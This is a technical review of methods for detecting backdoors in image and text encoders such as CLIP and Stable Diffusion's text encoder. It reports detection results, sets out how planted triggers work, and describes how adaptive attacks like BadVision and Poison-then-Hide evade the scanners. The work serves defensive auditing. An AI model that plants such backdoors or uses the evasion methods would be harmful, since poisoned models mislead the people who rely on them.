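Feng and colleagues show one clean and one backdoored example for each kind of encoder they tested. All are ResNets, convolutional networks with their depth in layers given by the number in their name. The true trigger is a white square in the lower right corner, 10 × 10 pixels for the encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and 24 × 24 for the others. The table gives all sizes as scores.

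| Encoder | True trigger | Patch found on clean encoder | Patch found on backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.047 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 0.098 | 0.118 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.098 | 0.191 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.011 | 0.111 | 0.053 |
| ResNet-50 from CLIP, image target | 0.011 | 0.167 | 0.054 |
| ResNet-50 from CLIP, caption target | 0.011 | 0.167 | 0.054 |

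The search finds a patch less than half the size of the real trigger on the small images, but more than four times its size on the large ones. Either the search stops at a patch much larger than necessary, or the real trigger does not reach a similarity of 0.99 on these encoders. The second explanation is plausible for the caption target, since Carlini and Terzis measured a similarity of only 0.78 between triggered images in their caption attack.

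In both cases, the score is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest working patch. A more thorough search could lower it for both clean and backdoored encoders. Two implementations of DECREE with different learning rates or numbers of steps can therefore give different scores for the same encoder.

The position of the patch is a second clue, although the verdict does not depend on it. The recovered masks cluster towards the lower right corner on backdoored encoders, where the real trigger was, but spread over most of the image on clean ones.

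The trigger's colour and texture affect the score more than its position does. Five encoders with a white square as the trigger had an average score of 0.037, while green and purple squares gave 0.082 and 0.081, close to the threshold. A square of random texture gave 0.016. Moving the white square to the centre or the upper left corner changed the score by less than 0.01.

Using the stamping test to confirm the recovered patch is partly circular. The search chose the patch because it raises the mean pairwise similarity to 0.99, so it will do the same in the test even if the suspect encoder is clean. Random control patches don't solve the problem, because an optimised patch should produce higher similarity than random ones on any encoder. A fairer control is a patch of the same size that the same search has optimised on a clean encoder. The auditor can then compare the similarity each patch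 produces on the encoder it was optimised on.

### Results on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues used DECREE to scan 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones. It flagged 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of the clean ones. The AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold, was 0.998, meaning that the backdoored encoder had the smaller mask in 99.8% of comparisons between a backdoored encoder and a clean one.

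The three encoders that DECREE missed all had caption targets that used the word "one". The attack had tied the trigger to a list of captions, such as "a photo of a one" and "a blurry photo of the one". Feng and colleagues blame this list, because several target captions spread the triggered embeddings over a wider region than a single target image does. The list can't be the whole explanation, because the encoders with "truck" and "priority" as targets used the same phrasings and DECREE caught all 24 of them. Perhaps DECREE missed the "one" encoders because "one" is a vaguer word that appears in captions of every sort.

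The three missed encoders were close to the threshold, and Feng and colleagues note that a slightly higher one would have caught them. The AUROC within the CLIP group was 1.000, so even these encoders had smaller masks than every clean one. To use a higher threshold, an auditor needs clean encoders of the same kind to check how far it can rise before it produces false alarms.

Both false alarms came from the 30 clean ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10, a rate of nearly 7% in that group. False alarms matter a good deal when most of the encoders being audited are clean.

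The evidence is narrower than the number 444 suggests. Of the 111 clean encoders, 75 work on 32 × 32 images from CIFAR-10. The CLIP encoders all come from one downloaded model, which Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet. The clean examples they show for the two CLIP attacks have the same mask size, 25,205.1, so the two groups of 12 clean CLIP encoders may well be the same 12. No encoder had more than about 38 million parameters, and none was a vision transformer, the design used in most of today's larger CLIP models. The backdoors were also strong, because the experimenters had discarded any below a minimum strength.

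### Running time and data

A scan took about 16 seconds on a ResNet-18 and 20 seconds on a ResNet-34. On the same encoders, ABS took about 3 and 6 minutes, and Neural Cleanse took about 5 and 10 minutes. Both methods also require a classifier, which took more than an hour to train. The scan is faster mostly because it searches for one patch per encoder instead of one per class. These times are for 32 × 32 images, and a large model with large images will take longer.

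The search needs few images. The average score for one type of backdoored encoder was 0.037 with 1,000 unlabelled images, 0.035 with 100 and 0.034 with 50. The slight fall is expected, because a patch that works on 50 particular images is easier to find than one that works on 1,000. Scores should also fall on a clean encoder, which would make a false alarm more likely. Feng and colleagues report this comparison only for backdoored encoders, so they don't show how much using fewer images lowers the scores of clean ones. An auditor who has 1,000 images is therefore better off using all of them.

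The images don't have to come from the encoder's training data. Feng and colleagues used STL-10 images as the shadow dataset to scan encoders trained on CIFAR-10, and the scores still separated clean from backdoored encoders. They reason that the attack depends on a strong link between the trigger and the target's embedding, so the choice of images hardly matters. This is consistent with BadEncoder, which trains the encoder so that the trigger overrides whatever the image shows.

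This is a mild test of unfamiliar data, though, because STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. If an auditor had only satellite photographs or medical scans, a general-purpose encoder might give those images similar embeddings to begin with. A patch would then need to change the embeddings less to make them match, even on a clean encoder.

### An attacker who penalises clustering

Feng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how DECREE works. This attacker adds a penalty for clustering to the usual attack loss:

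$$L_{\text{adapt}} = L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha M'_e$$

Here $M'_e$ is the mean pairwise similarity of triggered images on the backdoored encoder, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. They trained ten ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 for each value of $\alpha$, with a picture of a truck as the target, and reported the averages.

| $\alpha$ | Score | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
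|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 99.73% | 76.22% |
| 0.5 | 0.084 | 93.60% | 72.95% |
| 1 | 0.140 | 69.90% | 72.48% |
| 2 | 0.276 | 31.00% | 72.08% |

At $\alpha = 1$ the average score is above the threshold, so DECREE no longer flags a typical encoder, but the trigger works on only 70% of images. The two goals conflict because images close to one target are also close to each other, so spreading them out moves them away from the target.

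But the attacker does not need to reach a score of 0.140. If the score and the success rate change linearly between $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the score crosses 0.1 at a success rate of about 87%. An attacker who only needs the trigger to work most of the time might accept that. The loss of more than three points of clean accuracy could be a bigger problem for the attacker, if anyone has a baseline to compare it with.

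Evading the search therefore measurably weakens this attack. However, the experiment covers only one penalty on one type of small encoder, and that penalty acts on the real trigger's cluster, which the attack can't work without. An attacker could instead leave that cluster alone and make other patches less effective, so that the search has no partly effective patches to lead it to the trigger.

### Vision transformers and larger CLIP models

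The most useful later test of the threshold comes from *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025), a paper about removing backdoors. They ran DECREE on two CLIP models, the smaller ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. Both use vision transformers, which cut an image into square tiles and process the tiles together. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of which carried a trigger and a caption with the word "banana".

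The three kinds of trigger used were a 16 × 16 patch of random noise, noise blended into the whole image at 20% strength, and WaNet, which slightly warps the image.

| Model | Clean | Patch | Blended noise | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.147 | 0.021 | 0.045 | 0.092 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.301 | 0.019 | 0.036 | 0.044 |

A threshold of 0.1 classifies all eight models correctly, although only narrowly for warping on the smaller architecture. Abdelraheem and colleagues describe the masks on backdoored models as an order of magnitude smaller than on the clean model. That is true for only one of the six backdoored models, the patch on ViT-L/14. In the narrowest case, the mask is 63% as large as on the clean model.

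Surprisingly, DECREE catches the two image-wide triggers. Blending at 20% strength corresponds to a mask value of 0.2 everywhere, so the real trigger would score 0.2 and be classified as clean. A warp moves pixels, which no combination of mask and pattern can reproduce. The search evidently finds some other, smaller pattern that leads to the same cluster.

A further experiment suggests that the recovered patterns are related to the planted backdoor. To guess the target class, Abdelraheem and colleagues stamped the patterns on clean images and checked which ImageNet class the backdoored model assigned to them. They then trained the model further on images with the recovered pattern and captions for that class, and subtracted the resulting change from the backdoored model's weights. On ViT-B/32, the success rate of the real warping trigger fell from 93.12% to 0.64%, and that of the real blended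 trigger from 99.67% to 0.90%. Clean accuracy fell by about 4 to 6 points.

These results also contradict Feng and colleagues' earlier conclusion that warping triggers hardly work on encoders. They had tried to plant one with BadEncoder's method, and it succeeded on only 10% of images, no better than chance. Poisoned captions evidently plant such triggers well enough.

The clean column matters most for setting the threshold. Feng and colleagues' clean examples scored between 0.111 and 0.191, while the clean ViT-L/14 scored 0.301. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, add two larger models from systems that answer questions about pictures. Their backdoored CLIP ViT-L, which takes 336-pixel images, scored 0.220. Their backdoored EVA ViT-G/14, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, scored 0.498. Liu and Zhang describe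 both scores as close to those of the clean encoders.

The threshold of 0.1 carries over to transformers in the sense that clean ones have scored above it, some by a wide margin. But how much the smallest patch must shrink before DECREE flags an encoder depends on the model. For a ResNet that scores 0.111 when clean, a slightly smaller patch than normal is enough. If a backdoor in EVA shrank the smallest patch from about 0.5 to 0.15, DECREE would still pass the encoder, even though the patch was less than a third of its normal size.

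The auditor can avoid this by comparing the suspect with a clean encoder of the same architecture, as Abdelraheem and colleagues do to judge their own results. The auditor should run the same program with the same settings on both. Abdelraheem and colleagues changed the timing of the learning-rate steps and, for the larger model, the batch size, and either change could shift the scores. A single clean encoder also doesn't show how much clean encoders vary. Several would be better, but for a large CLIP model there may be only a few with the same architecture, and the auditor has to trust that they are clean.

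### Backdoors that score like clean encoders

Liu and Zhang's attack, BadVision, uses the other method of evading DECREE, which the work on the clustering penalty did not test. During training, they repeatedly search for patterns that gather the embeddings of unrelated images, much as DECREE does, and train the encoder to respond to those patterns as the clean encoder would. The real trigger keeps its full effect, with an attack success rate between 98% and 100%. DECREE's scores of 0.220 and 0.498 are far above the threshold below which it flags an encoder.

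The trade-off between score and success rate that Feng and colleagues measured is therefore specific to the penalty they tried. Triggered images still cluster together in BadVision. On the CLIP model, their average similarity to the target was about 0.85, so their mean pairwise similarity must be at least 0.72. An auditor who had the trigger could measure this directly, but the search doesn't lead to the trigger.

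For comparison, Liu and Zhang planted BadEncoder's backdoor in the same two models, and DECREE flagged both. Only the EVA result counts as a proper detection, because the trigger succeeded there on at least 99% of images. The backdoor did not work on CLIP, where the trigger succeeded on about 2% of images. The CLIP encoder was also badly damaged, as its embeddings of ordinary images had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.55 with those of the original encoder.

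*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes attacks in which the trigger is a concept, such as a clock, a mirror or a cushion, rather than a stamp. DECREE detected none of ten CLIP models with such backdoors, and another detector, SSL-Cleanse, detected one. The counts are reported without scores, so it is unclear whether the masks were far above the threshold or just missed it. A search for one fixed pattern in one fixed place is poorly suited to a trigger that can look different in every photograph. According to Abdelraheem and colleagues, earlier work had also found that DECREE misses BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its patch for CLIP, and DECREE missed two further attacks, SSLBackdoor and CTRL, in the original tests.

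Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, tested a backdoor that stays inactive in the published encoder and starts to work after a user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. They ran DECREE on ResNet-50 models with the usual threshold. It flagged none of ten clean models, none of five attacked models before fine-tuning and none of five afterwards. The result before fine-tuning is expected, because the trigger then succeeded on only 0.01% of images and there was no working shortcut to find. DECREE also missed the backdoor after fine-tuning, when the trigger succeeded on 87% of images.

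Jin and colleagues report that the recovered pattern did not resemble the real trigger and that the mask was not concentrated in any one place. Their trigger is a faint pattern added to the whole image, but DECREE caught blended noise on CLIP, so the type of trigger alone doesn't explain why it missed this backdoor. The training method may matter more. Their attack trains the model with class labels, so triggered images only have to fall on the target's side of a classifier's boundary. Their embeddings can do that while spread over a wide region, so even the real trigger might not reach the 0.99 similarity that the search requires.

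## Searching for a trigger with the help of the text encoder

DECREE can miss a trigger that makes images match the target's caption without making their embeddings nearly identical. In a vision-language model, an auditor can search for such a trigger directly, because the text encoder can embed any name as a possible target.

### Names in place of labels

The auditor starts with a list of names, such as the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet benchmark, puts each one into a phrase like "a photo of a mushroom", and embeds the phrases. To test whether a pattern acts as a trigger for "mushroom", the auditor adds it to unlabelled images and counts how many the model then assigns to that name. If the model classifies almost none of the original images as mushrooms but 90% of the altered ones, the pattern is overriding the images' content.

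The text encoder allows a class-by-class search like that of Neural Cleanse without labelled images or a trained classifier. However, the possible captions for a CLIP model are endless, so the search can't cover them all as it can cover an ordinary classifier's classes. A longer list of captions is more likely to include the attacker's target, but it takes longer to search and makes a false alarm more likely. The search also needs a matching text encoder, so it doesn't work on an encoder that learned from images alone.

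*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) picks the likeliest name from the list with one quick search, then looks for a trigger for that name only. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) looks for a trigger for every name on the list and checks whether one name stands out.

### How InverTune picks a likely target

1. Classify a set of images with the zero-shot method and record how often each name comes up.
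2. Search for one weak pattern that, added to every image, makes the model misclassify as many as possible. Any wrong name will do.
3. Classify the images again with the pattern added.
4. Take the name whose share has risen most as the likely target.

Researchers call the pattern in step 2 a universal adversarial perturbation, and clean models are vulnerable to such patterns too. Let $s_k(x)$ be the cosine similarity between image $x$ and the text for name $k$, and let $y$ be the image's own class. The search looks for a pattern $r$ of limited size that makes the following quantity as large as possible on average:

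$$\max_{k \neq y} s_k(x + r) - s_y(x + r)$$

This formula uses the true class of each image. An auditor without labels could instead use the class the model predicts for the unaltered image, since the aim is only to change the model's answer.

The search can push images towards any wrong name, so it tends to find the one that is easiest to reach. In a backdoored model, this is often the attacker's target. In the conference version of *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this on a model with a backdoor for "mushroom". Triggered images from ten classes had a similarity of about 0.24 with the mushroom text. Except for the real mushrooms, their similarity with the text for their own class was only 0.08 to 0.14. Images with the adversarial pattern gave much the same results, but the two groups formed separate clusters in the image embedding space, and neither joined the real mushrooms.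 The adversarial pattern therefore reveals the backdoor's target but is not a copy of the trigger.

Sun and colleagues also give a proof that the search will find the target. It assumes that moving an embedding towards the target text is the most efficient way to raise its similarity with any text. That assumption is most of what needs proving, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

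Sun and colleagues planted six backdoors in CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, all targeting "mushroom", and tested them on 50,000 images. The table shows how many percentage points the "mushroom" share rose by, which name came next, and how well the real and rebuilt triggers worked.

| Attack | Trigger | Gain for "mushroom" | Next name | Real trigger's success | Rebuilt trigger's success |
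|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | Optimised patch | 97.23 | Agaric, 2.13 | 98.36% | 89.72% |
| Blended | Noise over the whole image | 61.06 | Doormat, 4.76 | 96.35% | 90.21% |
| BadNet | Patch of noise | 39.93 | Echidna, 23.28 | 87.73% | 83.73% |
| SIG | Faint stripes | 37.40 | Agaric, 17.59 | 82.57% | 76.38% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 26.38 | Agaric, 25.99 | 96.18% | 90.81% |
| BadEncoder | White patch | 4.20 | Pillow, 0.58 | 80.13% | 75.58% |

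The method identifies the right target in all six cases, but the margins vary widely. For WaNet, "mushroom" leads "agaric", itself a kind of mushroom, by only 192 images out of 50,000. For BadEncoder, the adversarial pattern caused barely one image in 25 to be classified as a mushroom. BadEncoder trains the encoder to match images to a target picture instead of a caption, which may leave a weaker link to the word "mushroom".

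A large gain does not prove that a model has a backdoor. On the BadNet model, more than half of the images moved to "echidna", "ocarina" or "switch", which nobody had targeted. These three names and "chain mail" are also among the 20 largest gainers on the Blended, SIG and WaNet models. All of these models started from the same OpenAI release, so that release probably has weak spots of its own. Step 4 also returns a name on a clean model, because some name always gains the most. To find out whether there is a backdoor at all, an auditor should run the same search on a clean reference model and compare the gains.

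### The four terms of InverTune's trigger search

Once the auditor has a likely target, InverTune searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $t$. It combines them with each image $x$ as DECREE does to give a stamped image $x'$. The search minimises a weighted sum of four terms. In the table, $f$ is the suspect image encoder with its embeddings scaled to length 1, $y$ is now the likely target, and $\tau$ is a temperature of 0.07.

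| Term | Formula | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the target text | $-\log \dfrac{e^{s_y(x')/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x')/\tau}}$ | 5 | Brings the stamped image closer to the target name than to the others |
| Preservation of embeddings | $\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert_2$ | 0.5 | Limits how far the stamp moves the embedding |
| Visual similarity | $1 - \text{SSIM}(x', x)$ | 1 | Keeps the stamped image looking like the original |
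| Sparsity | $\lVert m \rVert_1$ | 0.01 | Keeps the mask small |

SSIM, the structural similarity index, is a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, with a value of 1 for identical pictures.

Alignment matters most. When Sun and colleagues left it out, the rebuilt trigger succeeded on fewer than 1% of images for all six attacks. Leaving out the preservation of embeddings hurt the search for image-wide triggers most. Success fell from 76% to 10% for the stripes and from 90% to 25% for the blended noise, but rose slightly for BadNet's patch. It seems odd that limiting an embedding's movement should help a trigger work, but the limit may stop the search from settling on a crude pattern that works only on the images at hand. Leaving out visual similarity also made success fall sharply for the stripes and the blended noise, and rise for BadNet's patch.

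The sparsity term makes the search depend on the expected shape of the trigger. With ten times the usual weight on sparsity, success fell to 0.05% for the stripes but stayed at 63% for BadEncoder's white patch. A high weight favours small masks, so the search works poorly for a trigger that covers the whole image. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger's shape should therefore try several weights, and can compare the resulting triggers by their success rates without labels.

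With the default weights, the rebuilt triggers' attack success rates are within 9 percentage points of the real ones. For BadNet, BadEncoder and BadCLIP, whose real triggers sit in the lower right corner, the rebuilt pattern appears there too. For the image-wide triggers, the search produces irregular patterns that have the same effect. InverTune then repairs the model by fine-tuning the neurons that react to the rebuilt trigger, which cut BadCLIP's success rate from 98.36% to 0.49%.

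A high success rate alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. Jindal and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a clean CLIP model adapted to Caltech101, a set of photographs of common objects. It found a pattern that sent 99.64% of images to the class they were checking, and found patterns that worked about as well for other classes. A search with few constraints can find a working pattern for almost any class name, so the useful evidence is how small or faint the pattern can be, or how much easier it is to find one for a particular name than for the rest.

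Sun and colleagues also tested two attackers who know the method and train the backdoor to resist the trigger search. The trigger was easier to hide than the target. InverTune still identified the target both times, but its rebuilt trigger worked on 95.77% of images against one attacker and only 63.51% against the other, while the real triggers worked on about 99%.

### A backdoor outside both encoders

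Many organisations adapt CLIP to their own classes by prompt tuning. They leave both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and learn vectors that work better than the words "a photo of a". These vectors go into the text encoder with the class name. A version called CoCoOp trains a small two-layer network to produce some of the vectors from the image's embedding, so the text embedding for "dog" changes slightly from image to image.

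Jindal and colleagues consider a company that sends its data to an outside provider and gets back a prompt-tuned model. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in the added network. A faint trigger barely changes the image embedding, but the network amplifies the change. Its outputs for triggered images form a tight cluster, which shifts the text embeddings so that the model predicts the target class. The best-known attack of this kind is called BadCLIP, but it is different from the patch attack of the same name that InverTune was tested against.

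Testing the encoders doesn't reveal the backdoor here, because they are exact copies of the originals. DECREE would give the same score as for the original CLIP, which would be correct for the encoder but misleading about the delivered model. An auditor who already suspected a particular trigger could apply the stamping test to the outputs of the added network, where the clustering occurs. Without a suspected trigger, the auditor has to search for one using the complete classifier.

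### How CLIP-Inspector searches

CLIP-Inspector looks for an image-wide trigger $\delta$ for each candidate class $c$. It may change each pixel value by at most 4/255, or four steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. Within that limit, the search maximises the average margin over $N$ unlabelled images:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[s_c(x_i+\delta) - \max_{k \neq c} s_k(x_i+\delta)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \frac{4}{255}$$

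The expression in brackets is the margin, which is the image's similarity with the candidate class minus its highest similarity with any other class. If these similarities are 0.20 and 0.25, the margin is −0.05. The model assigns the image to the candidate once the margin is positive. In tests on four datasets, triggers found this way worked on 91% of images when the candidate was the true target. Maximising only the similarity with the candidate gave 78%, presumably because a pattern can raise the similarity with several classes at once.

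The steps are as follows:

1. Collect 1,000 unlabelled images that show none of the candidate classes.
2. Choose the candidate classes. The experiments used 50, or all of them if the dataset had fewer.
3. For each class, start from a random faint pattern and improve it in a single pass through the images, 32 at a time.
4. Measure the pattern's attack success rate on other images.
5. Score each class by its success rate and its average loss, which is the negative of the margin.
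6. Flag the model if the highest score is at least 2.

The images have to be unrelated to the candidates because the model would assign real pictures of a class to that class even without a trigger. Jindal and colleagues took them from Open Images, a large public collection. Triggers rebuilt with images from the model's own task worked only slightly better, with an average success rate of 98.6% compared with 95.3% for Open Images.

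They recommend at least 1,000 images, since the success rate fell to 89% with 500 images and 60% with 100. But a single pass through fewer images also means fewer improvement steps. When they used all 1,000 images in batches of 64, which also halves the number of steps, the success rate was 88.5%, almost the same as with 500 images. An auditor with few images might therefore recover most of the loss by making more passes.

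To compute the score, write $a_c$ for the success rate of class $c$ and $\ell_c$ for its loss, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ taken over all candidate classes:

$$S(c) = \frac{a_c - \mu_a}{\sigma_a} - \frac{\ell_c - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

A class scores high if its trigger works unusually well and its loss is unusually low. CLIP-Inspector then rescales the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a class with a final score of 2 is two standard deviations above the model's average class.

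### Forty-seven of fifty models

Jindal and colleagues prompt-tuned five models on each of ten datasets, one clean and four with different backdoors. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly. It flagged 38 of the 40 backdoored models and one of the ten clean ones. A detector that flagged every model would have classified 40 correctly.

CLIP-Inspector raised one false alarm on ten clean models, which are too few for a useful estimate of the false-alarm rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 45%, and even a rate of 10% would be a nuisance if backdoors are rare. CLIP-Inspector detected 38 backdoored models and identified the correct target class for 37 of them.

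The AUROC was 0.973 for CLIP-Inspector, 0.495 for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for an adapted version of Pixel Backdoor, which looks for a trigger that changes as few pixels as possible. A chart in the supplement to *CLIP-Inspector* gives each method's highest class score, averaged over the ten datasets:

| Models | CLIP-Inspector | Neural Cleanse | Pixel Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
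| Clean | 0.74 | 8.87 | 3.20 |
| BadCLIP for prompt tuning | 6.00 | 10.49 | 3.92 |
| Blended noise | 6.05 | 9.92 | 8.70 |
| SIBA (faint changes to 3% of pixels) | 6.04 | 10.57 | 3.81 |
| WaNet (warping) | 5.27 | 10.77 | 2.99 |

Neural Cleanse gives high scores to clean and backdoored models alike, so its score barely helps to tell them apart. Pixel Backdoor clearly separates backdoored models from clean ones only for the blended-noise attack. The comparison favours CLIP-Inspector, though, because none of the four attacks uses an opaque patch, the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse was designed to find. The result shows that searches for small triggers fail on faint ones, but it doesn't show that CLIP-Inspector would outperform them on patches.

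The false alarm came from a dataset of aircraft models. The two misses were the warping backdoor on a dataset of textures and the prompt-tuning BadCLIP on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs. Jindal and colleagues attribute the errors to classes that the model can hardly tell apart. On EuroSAT, the rebuilt trigger succeeded on 99.6% of images in a separate test, but the target class didn't stand out enough from the others.

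EuroSAT also has only ten classes, which limits how high the score can go. Among $n$ rescaled scores, the largest cannot exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 7 for 50 classes but only 3 for ten. The threshold of 2 is therefore much harder to reach with so few classes.

### The largest of fifty scores

A long list has the opposite problem, because the rule looks only at the highest score. A normally distributed score exceeds 2 about 2.3% of the time. If the 50 class scores of a clean model were independent normal draws, the chance that at least one exceeded 2 would be

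$$1 - 0.9772^{50} \approx 0.68$$

The rule would then flag about two-thirds of clean models, and the largest score would average about 2.25. With ten names, it would flag 21% of clean models, and with 1,000 names, almost all of them.

The real clean models did much better: their largest scores averaged 0.74, and only one of the ten reached the threshold. So their class scores can't have behaved like independent normal draws. An average of 0.74 is surprisingly low, since rescaled scores rarely have such a small maximum unless a few classes fall far below the rest.

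A remark in the supplement to *CLIP-Inspector* may explain the low average. It treats one score as invalid because the rebuilt trigger worked on fewer than half of the images. No class in the clean Caltech101 model had a success rate above 34%, so this condition would invalidate every class's score. If the paper applied the condition throughout and counted invalid scores as zero, the average would be low. The published decision rule omits the condition, so an auditor who implements only that rule could get far more false alarms than the experiments suggest.

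It would be safer to require a success rate of at least 50% as well as a high score, and to raise the score threshold for longer lists. Under the normal assumption, a threshold of about 3.1 would limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% with 50 names. Most backdoored models score well above that. No model could reach that threshold with only ten names, so shorter lists need a lower one. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a small group of known clean and backdoored models, which avoids the normal assumption but requires the auditor to obtain or train such models.

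### Backdoored encoders and an attacker who knows the method

CLIP-Inspector needs only a model that matches images to names, so it can also test ordinary CLIP models, which lack the added network. Jindal and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with three blended triggers and ran the search unchanged.

| Blended trigger | Real trigger's success | Rebuilt trigger's success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99.7% | 98.75% | 6.15 |
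| Triangle | 86.1% | 96.88% | 5.93 |
| Written text | 94.7% | 62.4% | 4.38 |

All three score well above 2. The paper states that the method also distinguished clean models from backdoored ones in this test, but the results table includes no clean models. The test shows that the search can work on a backdoored encoder, but three cases of one type of attack provide little evidence about its error rates.

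They also tested an attacker who trains a prompt-tuned model to respond to the exact trigger but ignore slightly altered copies. This makes it harder to find a pattern close enough to work, but it also weakened the attack, lowering the real trigger's average success rate from 99% to 64%. They count eight of ten backdoored models as detected. They call the score of one of the two failures invalid because its rebuilt trigger worked on only 31% of images, yet they count the model for the texture dataset as detected even though its rebuilt trigger worked on only 32%. Applying the 50% condition consistently gives seven out of ten.

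### When the target is not on the list

Sun and colleagues argue that a missing target does little harm, because the ImageNet names are varied enough that the list will usually include something similar. Their best evidence comes from a test in which they took the BadCLIP model with "mushroom" as its target, whose trigger worked on 98.36% of images, and repaired it as if the target were something else.

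| Name used for the repair | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Mushroom (the real target) | 0.49% |
| Agaric | 0.97% |
| Maillot (a swimsuit) | 49.38% |
| Cardigan | 57.56% |
| Bee | 78.88% |

A name close in meaning to the real target works almost as well as the target itself, while an unrelated name leaves most of the backdoor in place. This supports the argument only for targets that have such a name on the list. ImageNet contains several kinds of mushroom, but nothing close to a politician's name or a company's slogan. An auditor who suspects a particular motive should add the names that an attacker with that motive would choose.

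Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector only with the true target among the candidates, so their results don't show how it performs when the target is missing. If an auditor picked 50 of the 1,000 ImageNet names at random, they would include the target only 5% of the time. The customer of a prompt-tuned classifier knows all the class names, so the auditor can search every one. A scan of 50 names took less than an hour on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so 1,000 names should take less than a day.

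A general-purpose CLIP model has no such complete list of names. If the target is missing from the list, the model would assign triggered images to the nearest name available, and the search for that name might succeed instead. We don't know how far that name would stand out from the others, so it makes sense to also run DECREE, which needs no names. Neither search can find a trigger that consists of words in a caption.

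## Detecting backdoors in the text encoder

A trigger can also be a piece of text, such as an odd character, a word or a whole sentence. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) planted backdoors with such triggers in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. A single emoji or non-Latin character in the prompt could make the system follow a hidden description instead of the user's, and planting one backdoor took less than two minutes.

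In late 2025, Wang and colleagues published AMDET (Assimilation Matters in Detection), a scanner for text encoders. It needs unlabelled prompts, full access to the weights and a clean reference model.

### Why pixel searches fail on words

DECREE improves its patch in small steps, which works because a pixel can be made slightly brighter or darker. Text can't be adjusted this way, because a text encoder splits each prompt into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) from a fixed vocabulary, and a token is either in the prompt or not. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives $V^k$ possible triggers of $k$ tokens. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a computer can try every one-token trigger, but there are 2.5 billion two-token triggers and 125 trillion three-token triggers, and the auditor doesn't know how long the trigger is.

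The encoder turns each token into an input vector before processing it, and a search can adjust that vector gradually. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* that a simple search may end on a vector that matches no real token, so they restrict their search to weighted mixtures of real tokens.

*LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) detects backdoors in language models where each trigger forces the output towards a vector the attacker has chosen. It inserts freely adjustable vectors into clean sentences and searches for the abnormal outputs that triggers produce, rather than trying to recover the trigger words. It was tested on 960 models, half of them backdoored, and classified 92.8% correctly. AMDET also searches with a freely adjustable vector, but it looks for a particular change inside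 the prompt.

### Token outputs that become alike

A text encoder computes an output vector for every token in the prompt, including a start token, an end token and any padding that fills the prompt up to a fixed length. CLIP uses the output at the end token as the embedding of the whole text, while Stable Diffusion uses the outputs of all the tokens. Write $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ for the outputs of a prompt with $N$ tokens. Wang and colleagues measure how alike they are with

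$$\text{Sim} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i, x_j)$$

The calculation is the same as for mean pairwise similarity, but the pairs come from a single prompt instead of from different images.

Wang and colleagues computed this token similarity for 375 ordinary and 375 triggered prompts on three kinds of text encoder: CLIP; LongCLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts; and SigLIP, which learns by judging each image-text pair separately instead of picking the right match out of a batch. Triggered prompts typically scored around 0.8, clearly higher than ordinary ones on all three. The researchers call this effect "feature assimilation".

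### How the trigger attracts attention

The explanation lies in the encoder's attention layers, where each token gathers information from the others by taking a weighted average of vectors computed from them. The weights add up to 1, and a token's weight is the attention it receives. In CLIP's text encoder, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

Most of the attention in a clean CLIP model goes to the start token. Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu (2024), in *Text Embedding is Not All You Need*, found that it receives on average 20 times as much attention as other tokens. The start token is the same in every prompt, so it carries little information about the text.

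A clean text encoder concentrates its attention on the start token, while a backdoored one concentrates it on the trigger. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "zzzz a man with glasses", where "zzzz" is the trigger. If the outputs for "man" and "glasses" are both averages weighted mostly toward "zzzz", they end up similar and carry little information about men or glasses. During backdoor training, token similarity rose almost in step with the shift in attention, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that one causes the other.

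*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) provides independent evidence for the shift in another kind of model, language models that label film reviews as positive or negative. Some of the attention in these models normally goes to separators such as full stops. Inserting the trigger redirected that attention to the trigger in 86% of the backdoored models, compared with 1% of the clean ones.

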